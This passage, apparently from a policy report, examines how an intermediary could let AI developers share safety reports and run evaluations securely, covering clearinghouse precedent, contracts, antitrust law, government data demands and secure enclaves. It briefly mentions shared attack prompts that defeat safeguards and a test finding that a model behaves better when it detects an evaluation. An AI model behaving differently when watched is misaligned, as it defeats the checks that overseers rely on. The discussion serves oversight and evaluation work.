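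The hedge fund Elliott said the cancellation cost it $456 million in profits. It complained that the exchange had not investigated why the price was rising, had no published policy for cancelling trades, and gave Elliott no chance to object. Before the cancellation, members worried about their margin calls had telephoned the LME's chief executive, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades. Jane Street, a trading firm that claimed about $15 million, said traders needed confidence that "trades entered in good faith are respected" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

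The exchange won in the High Court in 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped theirs, according to LME's *Judicial review*. Both sides accepted that the exchange could cancel trades only in exceptional circumstances, and the appeal judges had no doubt that these were exceptional. The judges also accepted that Elliott's agreements were property, but subject from the start to the exchange's power to cancel them, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*.

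The Financial Conduct Authority did fine the LME £9,245,900, but for its controls and not for the cancellation (*Final Notice*, 2025). The exchange had automatic price bands that rejected trades too far from recent prices. At about 04:49 on 8 March, junior staff in Hong Kong switched off the nickel bands because they were blocking genuine trades. Nobody had trained the staff to consult senior managers first, and the managers who cancelled the trades that day did not know the bands were off. The exchange took more than two months to tell the regulator.

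The FCA found that the price rose faster than it could have with the bands working as designed. The LME replied that the regulator had not found that the bands could have prevented the underlying disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). Both statements can be true, because the bands would have slowed the rise without removing the short positions behind it. The exchange has since limited daily price moves to 15% and required weekly reports of large private positions. The fine was about a fortieth of Elliott's claimed loss, and none of it went to compensate the traders.

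Cancelling the trades was probably better than letting a chain of defaults begin. But LME Clear had a stake in the choice, since its own capital would have absorbed losses before the surviving members' fund did. Having its own money at risk makes a clearinghouse careful about margin, but it also gives the clearinghouse a reason to avoid defaults at the expense of traders who are winning. The High Court found that the LME had acted for the market as a whole and not to favour one group. Elliott had to sue to get that question examined, and the ruling came nearly two years after the LME cancelled its trades.

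### What an AI intermediary could copy

An intermediary for AI developers could adopt a binding rulebook fairly easily. Before accepting a secret, it would state who may see it, what they may do with it and what penalty they would face for a breach. The nickel case suggests that the exceptions need the most care. Suppose a developer reports in confidence a flaw that turns out to affect rival models already running in hospitals. The intermediary will want to warn the other developers at once, even if it promised confidentiality. Its rules should set out in advance how serious the danger must be, who decides, how long the reporting developer has to object, and which outsider reviews the decision afterwards.

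Entry standards would carry over too. A clearinghouse tests whether members can pay. An AI body would test whether members can protect what they receive, and suspend any that could not. The Nasdaq case is a warning against making exceptions for important customers. If a sharing body is useful only with the largest developers as members, it will struggle to refuse one with poor security.

Margin would not work for an intermediary between AI developers, because it depends on a loss that everyone can measure and money can repair. LME Clear could work out within hours what each member owed because nickel had a market price. An unreleased test result has no market price, and an attack technique may be worth millions until every developer has fixed the flaw and almost nothing afterwards. A missed margin call is obvious the same day, whereas the leak at TSMC went on for nearly two years. After a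 default, the clearinghouse can restore the buyer's position by finding another seller, but no one can undo the leak of a training method to a competitor.

An AI intermediary would have no matched book either, because holding one developer's secrets does not offset the risk of holding another's. Sharing the losses would also create odd incentives. When a clearing member defaults, the surviving members pay, so they have good reason to want strict standards. After a leak from an AI intermediary, one of the developers sharing the loss may be the company that received the secret, and it could benefit from the leak.

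### Bonds, insurance and agreed damages

Money can still deter a leak that it cannot undo. The intermediary could post a bond, a sum held by an independent bank that goes to the injured developer if an arbitrator finds that the intermediary leaked its secret. A bond works like the damages in the earlier model, except that the money is already set aside and the developer has to prove the leak. With a bond of size K and a chance r of proof, the condition for honesty, which weighed lost future profits against the gain from betrayal, becomes

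q·δ·V/(1−δ) + r·K ≥ G

r is probably smaller than q, because customers can leave on suspicion alone, while an arbitrator will want evidence. Without a bond, the intermediary with a yearly profit of $10 million would resist a gain of up to $45 million. If a secret is worth $60 million to a buyer, the expected loss from the bond has to make up the other $15 million. That requires a bond of $75 million if r is 0.2, or $30 million if access logs and other records raised r to 0.5.

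A $75 million bond costs $3 million a year if the intermediary pays four percentage points more for its capital than the deposit earns. The members would have to cover that through their fees, because paying it from the intermediary's profits would reduce V and weaken the other deterrent.

Liquidated damages are a sum, set in the contract, that a party owes if it breaches. If an intermediary leaks a developer's secret, the developer can claim that sum without proving what the secret was worth, which it might be unable to do without revealing more of it. The developer must still prove that the leak happened, and courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. Without a bond or insurance, the developer also can't collect more than the intermediary can pay. Members could agree to similar damages for misusing one another's reports, and a large AI developer is more likely to be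 able to pay than a small non-profit.

Insurance would let a small intermediary promise more compensation than it could pay from its own funds. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the intermediary's security and charge more if that security is poor, as in nuclear power, where safety ratings affect premiums. But an insured intermediary loses less from a leak, so it has less reason to prevent one. A large deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, would restore some of that incentive, much as having its own capital at risk does for a clearinghouse.

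Insurers generally refuse to cover a policyholder's own deliberate wrongdoing. A policy might therefore pay after a burglary or a careless mistake, but not after the intermediary's managers sold a secret. The insurer would also need an agreed value for each secret and a way to assess the risk without reading the secret. That seems manageable for incident reports with a fixed payout of a few million dollars each. For model weights worth $5 billion, the payout would have to be a thousand times larger, and the insurer would have little experience to base a premium on.

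## Contracts, competition law and government demands for data

Bonds and insurance pay out only when somebody breaks a promise, so the promise needs careful drafting. Technology companies routinely sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) before showing each other anything valuable. An intermediary for AI developers would need stricter NDAs, because its members are rivals and some of their secrets are short enough to memorise.

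### What the contract has to cover

Suppose an intermediary receives from developer A a prompt that defeats A's own safeguards, and warns developer B.

The contract first defines the information it covers. If it covers everything A discloses, a judge may struggle to tell what B had to protect. If it covers only the prompt, B may use whatever it can infer from it, for example that A's unreleased model knows enough chemistry for the prompt to be dangerous. NDAs also usually exclude information that is public, that the recipient already had, or that the recipient later works out independently. B employs people full-time to attack models, so it can plausibly claim to have found the same prompt itself.

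A clause on permitted uses would let B test and repair its own models with the prompt, but not build an attack tool from it or describe A's weakness to customers. Outsiders can't easily judge how well existing terms do this because, as Felstead notes, few details are public about how the Frontier Model Forum's members share information. Some NDAs weaken the restriction with a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient's staff use anything they remember without consulting the files. That may be tolerable for a 300-page product plan, which is too long to memorize, but an engineer can remember a whole prompt or training trick.

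Limits on onward sharing name the people who may see the secret and bind their contractors to the same terms. They should also cover software, because an engineer at B who pastes A's warning into a third company's AI assistant has passed it to another developer, perhaps without thinking of that as disclosure.

An intermediary can't easily restrict where its employees work next. It might want them to wait a year before joining a developer whose rivals' secrets they have read, but California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids most such agreements, even those signed in another state. The developers could promise not to hire the intermediary's staff, but that raises antitrust problems. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies over agreements not to recruit one another's employees. A safer clause would let a developer hire the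 intermediary's former employees but keep them off related projects for a year.

Audit rights let someone check who opened the file and what they did with it. B won't want A's engineers searching its systems, so the auditor has to be independent. Deletion clauses work well for files, less well for backups, and badly for models. If B has trained a model on A's material, erasing the material doesn't change the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the algorithms it had developed from users' photos. A contract could require the same, though few developers would agree to destroy a model worth billions because of one report.

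The contract should let A seek an injunction as well as damages. An injunction is a court order that stops B from using or spreading the secret, and it is most useful in the first few days, while only a few people know.

### Proving that someone used an idea

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017 over an engineer who had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving Waymo. Waymo became suspicious partly because a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board that resembled its own. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets but settled during the trial for shares worth about $245 million. Waymo had records of the downloads, but an engineer who had only read and remembered the files would have left much less evidence.

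Suppose A shares a training method for safety testing only, and B's next model shows the same improvement. A starts with a 10% suspicion that B would copy the method. If B copied it, the improvement had a 90% chance of appearing. If B did not, the chance was still 30%, because many researchers were working on the problem. The probability that B copied is then

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

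A civil court generally requires a probability of copying above 50%. Developer A can strengthen its case by planting a marker, such as an odd but harmless setting that a copier would keep half the time and an honest developer would choose 1% of the time. If an auditor finds that setting in developer B's training code, the probability that B copied rises from 25% to about 94%.

A marker proves copying, but the copying may still be lawful. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put fictitious entries in its directory, and a rival's directory reproduced four of them. The rival still won, because copyright does not protect facts. A's contract therefore has to make the copying itself a breach. The contract could also protect honest recipients by requiring B to lodge a sealed, dated list of what it already knows before it opens A's report.

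### How a clean team works in a merger

Two companies planning a merger need each other's prices, costs and contracts to estimate how much the merger would save. But they remain competitors until the deal closes, and it may never close. They therefore often appoint a clean team, a walled-off group that is allowed to see both companies' sensitive data but can pass on only approved summaries.

Suppose two chemical suppliers plan to merge. Their lawyers first agree on a team to compare the companies' customer contracts, usually outside consultants and a few employees with no role in pricing or sales. Each company uploads its contracts to an online data room that only the team can open. The room logs every visit and blocks downloads. The team finds that the merged company could save $30 million to $40 million a year on transport, and drafts a report. Executives see the report only after antitrust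 lawyers have removed anything that would reveal what a particular customer pays. If the merger falls through, the team destroys the data and its members stay out of pricing and sales jobs for an agreed period.

Filtering sensitive information before it reaches a competitor has helped companies in court. In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth* (2011), a pharmacy company accused two health insurers of using their merger talks to coordinate against it. The appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the insurers had exchanged averages and general descriptions, with lawyers handling the more sensitive material. By contrast, the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million in 2018, an amount courts later reduced slightly, for taking control of PT Portugal too early. Among other things, Altice had received detailed commercial information without such safeguards.

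An AI intermediary could copy the data room, logs and lawyer's review that merger teams use, but staffing would be harder. A merger team works for a few months and can rely on consultants. An AI team would work indefinitely for companies that stay rivals. It would also need people who understand the newest models, and the developers would try to hire them away.

### When sharing information breaks competition law

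Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn price fixing and market division outright. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses.

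Competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told one another, on request, what they had last quoted to particular customers. If sellers can quickly learn of a rival's discount and match it, nobody gains much by discounting. The court later clarified in *United States v. Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not automatically illegal. Judges consider the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged. The riskiest exchanges involve current prices from named firms in an industry with few sellers.

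Frontier AI has few sellers, but a developer learns almost nothing about a competitor's prices from an attack prompt. Sharing an unreleased test result with a launch date attached is riskier. A developer that learns it has six months before a stronger product arrives can postpone its own launch or keep its prices up. An intermediary could pass on the danger the test revealed without the date or the name of the developer that supplied the result.

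Under a 1996 policy for health care, American competition enforcers normally allowed hospitals to exchange price and cost data if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. At least five hospitals had to contribute to each statistic, none could supply more than 25% of it, and the result had to hide who had supplied what. Five AI developers that pooled figures on their spending on safety tests would fail these conditions if one of them accounted for 40% of the total. Aggregation also doesn't work for sharing attacks, because developers need the individual prompts to repair their models. An intermediary that shares attacks therefore has to rely mainly on keeping commercial information out.

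### RealPage and the neutral hub

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors collude through a common third party. In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states accused RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software, of playing this role. They said competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and occupancy, and its software used the pooled data to recommend a rent for each flat. The department estimated that RealPage had about 80% of the American market for such software.

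On this account, keeping every lease record confidential would have protected the landlords from one another but not their tenants. RealPage could still have pushed rents up, because each landlord had reason to think its competitors were following similar recommendations.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a government fine. Under the settlement, it could no longer use competing landlords' private data when recommending a rent. It could still train its models on such data once the data were at least 12 months old, but it could not use them to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage also had to redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, stop surveying landlords for private information and accept an outside monitor. In a separate class action, more than two dozen property companies agreed to pay tenants over $141 million.

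The terms bind only RealPage, but they help show what enforcers worry about, and the 12-month requirement is much stricter than the old three-month one. An AI intermediary that tells B an attack works on its model leaves B to decide alone what to do. If the intermediary collected every member's launch plans and recommended a release date to each, it would look much more like RealPage.

### The guidance that disappeared

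The Justice Department withdrew the health-care policy in February 2023, and the FTC did the same that July. In December 2024 both agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These included "antitrust safety zones" to make low-risk arrangements more predictable, according to the law firm Pillsbury. One zone covered joint research as long as at least three comparable independent efforts remained. A safety project involving nearly every frontier developer might not have qualified. Another firm, Winston & Strawn, says the agencies apparently ran out of time to write a replacement and told businesses to read the statutes and case law instead.

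The agencies began work on new guidance on 23 February 2026. The Department of Justice asked for comments on several topics, including information and data sharing, and the deadline was 24 April, according to DLA Piper (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, described the update as still in progress on 1 July (*The Prompt*, 2026).

A developer that wants an answer sooner can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue. In a close precedent from 2014, the department told CyberPoint that it had no intention of challenging TruSTAR, a platform where companies would share reports of cyberattacks anonymously. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised answers within seven days for some collaborations. But a letter describes only the department's present intentions and does not stop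 a customer from suing.

European Union law leads to broadly similar results, but there is somewhat more written guidance. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, exchanging future prices or plans with competitors is especially serious, while sharing old, properly aggregated data is much safer. A separate regulation exempts many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is at most 25%, but the leading AI developers might well exceed that limit.

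Members of an EU hub can also become liable by staying silent. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message saying that it was capping their online discounts. The EU's top court held that a national court could presume that any agency that knew of the message had joined the collusion. An agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the message or offering other evidence. An AI developer in a European forum would need to object promptly to an improper proposal.

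### Should AI safety have its own exemption?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the usual model for an AI exemption. It lets private companies share signs of cyberattacks and defences against them without breaching antitrust law. It also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and it exempts the information they give the government from public-records requests. The Act does not permit companies to fix prices or to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

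Felstead, writing in *Lawfare*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some research shared between AI developers. It seems to cover a prompt that makes an AI assistant hand over a user's passwords, but probably not a test showing that a model behaves better when it detects signs of an evaluation. Felstead therefore proposes adding AI to the Act explicitly or passing a similar law for frontier models.

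The Act has become unreliable. Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and as of early December 2026 it was due to expire again on December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). After a lapse, the Act still protects information that companies shared while it was in force but not new reports, so an intermediary relying on it might have to pause at short notice.

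In September 2026 the argument moved from sharing information to slowing development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for an exemption.

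The suit may fail, but it shows that public statements alone can bring legal trouble. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies do not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues similarly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is suspicious of the request for an antitrust exemption. He said that when companies seek both regulation and an exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off", as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). He worries that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established ones cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion, and he had opposed withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he may still favour guidance. Gold's *Senators sought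 to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) describes an attempt to pass an exemption through Congress. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to one.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, arose because American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep a plastic competitor out of the national fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected the plastic product by 394 votes to 390.

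These objections apply much more strongly to a joint slowdown than to sharing information about attacks. A slowdown reduces what customers can buy, and the companies that agree to it decide how long it lasts. Warning a rival about an attack doesn't restrict anyone's output. Congress could therefore protect the exchange of information about attacks and incidents, keep the 2015 Act's ban on discussing competitive plans, and deal with slowdowns separately. To avoid entrenching large firms, it could require the intermediary to admit any developer that meets its security standards. The Supreme Court applied a similar principle in 1945, when it rejected Associated Press rules that helped member newspapers keep local competitors out of the association.

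### Who can demand the files

In an American civil case, lawyers can subpoena documents from an organisation that is not being sued, even if NDAs cover those documents. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit could, for example, try to obtain a forum's records of meetings among the four companies. A judge can narrow the demand or let only the opposing lawyers read the documents. A good contract therefore requires the intermediary to tell the information's owner about a demand at once, so that the owner can object before the intermediary hands anything over.

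The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything, and its report on cloud companies' AI partnerships drew on such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three others. In national security cases, the government can sometimes forbid the recipient of a demand to tell anyone about it, which would prevent an intermediary from giving the notice its contract promises. Congress can limit how agencies use the information they receive, much as US aviation rules restrict the use of safety reports against the pilots who file them.

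The intermediary can reduce its exposure to subpoenas by keeping less data. If it receives 20 reports a month and deletes each after three months, it holds about 60 reports that could be subpoenaed. If it deleted nothing for five years, it would hold 1,200. But it has to stop deleting reports when a court requires them as evidence. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing a lawsuit by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The general requirement lasted until September.

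### SWIFT and the US Treasury

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, carries payment instructions between banks. It depends on banks in many countries trusting it with their customers' transactions. Before 2010 it stored each message for 124 days at data centres in both the Netherlands and Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed.

The Virginia copy made those messages subject to American law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury sent SWIFT administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval, for large batches of messages that it wanted to search for evidence of terrorist financing. SWIFT complied but negotiated conditions. Treasury analysts could search only for named terrorism suspects or similar leads, an outside auditor checked the searches, and SWIFT's own staff could watch them and stop any that looked improper. Most of the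 banks' customers did not know about the programme until the New York Times revealed it in June 2006.

Belgium's privacy regulator found later that year that SWIFT had broken data-protection law, but closed the case in SWIFT's favour in 2008. Meanwhile, SWIFT built a centre in Switzerland and, from the end of 2009, stored messages between European banks only in Europe. The US Treasury could no longer easily subpoena them, so it needed Europe's agreement. The European Parliament rejected the first deal in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that summer. The revised deal required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each request and allowed overseers in Washington to block searches.

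The new checks were weaker in practice than on paper. Europol's data-protection supervisors inspected them and found that the written requests were too general to assess properly and that Europol had relied partly on information given orally. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had also been spying on SWIFT's network directly.

An AI intermediary should consider where its servers and all backups are located before it receives its first report. Moving them changes which government can order it to hand over data, but the new host country also has courts and intelligence agencies. SWIFT could hand over readable messages because it stored them in a form it could read.

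## Computing on secrets without handing them over

Encryption with a key held by someone else would have protected SWIFT's stored messages. But an intermediary that tests a model or compares two lists has to compute on the data, which normally means decrypting it first. Whoever controls the computer can then read it all. Special hardware can prevent much of this exposure in AI testing, and mathematical methods alone are enough for some smaller tasks.

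### How a secure enclave works

When an outside evaluator tests a model, the developer wants to keep its weights private and the evaluator wants to keep its questions private, because the developer might train its next model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

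A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key, which encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and disappears when the enclave shuts down.

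Encryption keeps the operator out, but users also need to know what the software inside the enclave will do with their data. Attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, of which software is running there. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a single character. The chip signs the hashes, and each user compares them with the hashes of software they have inspected. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from public source code and get an identical copy. Otherwise the hash shows only that the machine is running some fixed program. Users also send a fresh random number for the chip to include in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

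Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia has built enclave features into its recent ones. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that these features depend on an enclave in the machine's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD.

### An evaluation step by step

Suppose a testing body has 500 secret questions about cyberattacks, and a developer has an unreleased model.

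1. They agree on the code. The developer supplies a mock model that accepts the same inputs as the real one but has invented contents, and the evaluator writes its test program against the mock. Both sides read the final program, including the lines that determine what leaves the enclave.
2. They attest the hardware. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege. Each side then requests the signed report and checks the hashes for itself.
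3. They load the secrets. The developer sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator its encrypted questions, over connections that end inside the enclave.
4. They run the program, which only starts once both have approved it.
5. The enclave releases the approved result, perhaps that the model answered 140 of the 500 questions correctly, to whichever side the program names. It then shuts down and erases what it held.

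If an intermediary organised this test, it would keep only a score and a log, so a court could not get the weights from it. A government could order the operator to load different software next time, but the hashes would change, and both sides could refuse to send anything.

Trask and colleagues say the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat a sound enclave. Such collusion is much less likely than one employee being dishonest, but Crypto AG's customers also trusted a hardware maker, and it sold many of them rigged machines.

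### The trial with Anthropic and the UK government

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic supplied a model without showing the institute its weights. The institute supplied biology questions that Anthropic couldn't see, although Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Neither the weights nor the questions were actually secret, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions were five rows of a public dataset called CAMEL-bio.

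*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds went on moving the files, running the test and returning the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation once the model and data were in the enclave. Neither figure is a good guide to how long a frontier model would take, because the test used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

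The method still needed a lot of work before it could handle the largest models. They run on clusters of GPUs, so somebody has to schedule work across many enclaves, track its progress and settle who pays. The timing of messages between the GPUs could also reveal something about a model's design, even if the messages are encrypted. The evaluating researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. Participants also found the process too technical, and asked for something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

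Beers and Toner believe that the trial's partners have already dealt with the foundational research problems and that the remaining work is significant engineering. The timing leaks look like an exception, since OpenMined and its partners listed them for further research.

### Real secrets in 2026

OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed its central milestone, because neither organisation had entrusted the enclave with a real secret. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which an enclave did hold a real secret (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, older-generation model whose weights it has never published.

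AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested the model with questions on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical report doesn't give the scores or the running time, but it cites Nvidia's estimate that the enclave slows computing by less than 5%.

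The trial also had to protect any trade secrets in a developer's code, since both sides are supposed to read every program before it runs. OpenMined lets each side black out parts of its program. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data out of the enclave.

Google could not do this for all of Gemini's code, because rewriting it with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service verified the signed reports. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google for the evidence that Google could not read AVERI's questions. An independent intermediary could verify the reports instead, since anyone can in principle run a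 verification service.

Some evaluators want to look inside a model as well as read its answers. The think tank Pour Demain showed in 2026 that evaluators can record and alter a model's internal activity within an enclave. It measured a slowdown of 33% to 38%, according to Tinfoil (2026), whose product it used. The American standards agency NIST plans to use OpenMined's software in evaluations and draw on the results for voluntary standards.

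The next technical step is to protect larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 GPUs like the one in Google's trial just to hold its weights. NVIDIA says its newer systems can protect up to eight linked GPUs, each with more memory, but the largest models will need enclaves that span many machines.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken enclaves several times since 2025. In October of that year, a group mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD processors. Someone with physical access to a machine can attach a device to its memory and recover secrets, including private signing keys. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks attestation on Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation depends on the main processor's enclave. Two similar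 attacks earlier that year had worked only on an older type of memory. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

The manufacturers answered that their products were never meant to resist such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Nvidia's own paper on the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack that the company also considers out of scope.

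A full repair would require changing how processors encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for new hardware is not realistic. It adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. Guards can keep outsiders away, but a developer that sends its weights to an enclave in a competitor's data centre still depends on the competitor's staff leaving the machine alone. A neutral intermediary could therefore still be useful for controlling physical access to the machine.

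In 2026, researchers presented Fabricked, an attack on AMD's enclaves that needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that it let a malicious cloud company read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Enclaves are supposed to prevent this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already doubted that existing AI chips could withstand a well-funded government.

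For weights worth $5 billion, even a 0.1% chance that an enclave fails is an expected loss of $5 million, and nobody can yet show that the chance is much lower. Enclaves now look good enough to protect test questions and the weights of older models. But a developer would have good reason to keep its newest model on machines it controls and make the evaluator accept the remaining risk.

### Finding shared attackers without swapping lists

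Some tasks don't need special hardware. Suppose developers A and B have each banned accounts for trying to write malware, and they want to know which attackers have used both services. Neither wants to hand over its whole list, which contains customers' email addresses and shows what that developer can detect. Swapping hashes of the addresses wouldn't protect the addresses, because either developer could hash millions of likely ones and look for matches.

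Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. In one common version, both developers use the same public formula to turn each account's address into a number, and each picks a secret exponent. Suppose developer A's two addresses become 5 and 6, and developer B's become 5 and 7. A's secret exponent is 2 and B's is 3.

1. A squares its numbers and sends B the results, 25 and 36.
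2. B cubes these, and returns 15,625 and 46,656 in the same order.
3. B cubes its own numbers and sends A 125 and 343.
4. A squares these, and returns 15,625 and 117,649 in the same order.

Both developers now see 15,625 on both lists, because squaring and then cubing a number gives the same result as cubing and then squaring it. Each can tell from the order which of its own accounts matched. With numbers this small, B could take the square root of 36 and find A's other account. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, which makes the secret power practically impossible to undo. Each developer learns which account they share and how long the other's list is, though dummy entries can disguise the length. An ordinary computer can process thousands of accounts this way in seconds.

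The method doesn't check whether A and B are honest about their lists. B could add 100,000 ordinary customers to its list to find out which of them A has banned. An intermediary could limit the length of the lists and ask for evidence about a few randomly chosen entries, without holding either list in full.

Private set intersection also misses an attacker who uses a different address at each company. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) explores using language models inside an enclave to compare private documents by meaning rather than by exact match. Its test used 250 summaries of Wikipedia articles. A similar system might eventually match two developers' descriptions of the same attack, even though the wording would differ.

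### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from private inputs without showing them to one another. The simplest case is a sum. Suppose three developers want to know their total number of near misses last month, when A had 12, B had 30 and C had 7. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, ignoring the thousands, then keeps one piece and sends one to each competitor.

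| Secret number | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's 12 | 400 | 250 | 362 |
| B's 30 | 115 | 620 | 295 |
| C's 7 | 508 | 33 | 466 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 23 | 903 | 123 |

Each developer announces only its column total. The three totals add up to 1,049, so the answer is 49. B learns nothing about A's number from a piece such as 250, because the piece was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999. A and B could still pool their figures, subtract them from 49 and learn that C had 7. No cryptography can prevent this, because anyone who knows the answer and two of the figures can work out the third. Splitting also works for the key to an encrypted file, which is useful for weight escrow.

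The parties can add secret numbers with very little communication, but multiplying them generally requires exchanging messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word). PUMA, the first such system to run a model with 7 billion parameters, took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). At that speed, producing 1,000 answers of 200 tokens one after another would take almost two years. PUMA was also designed on the assumption that all three parties would follow the rules.

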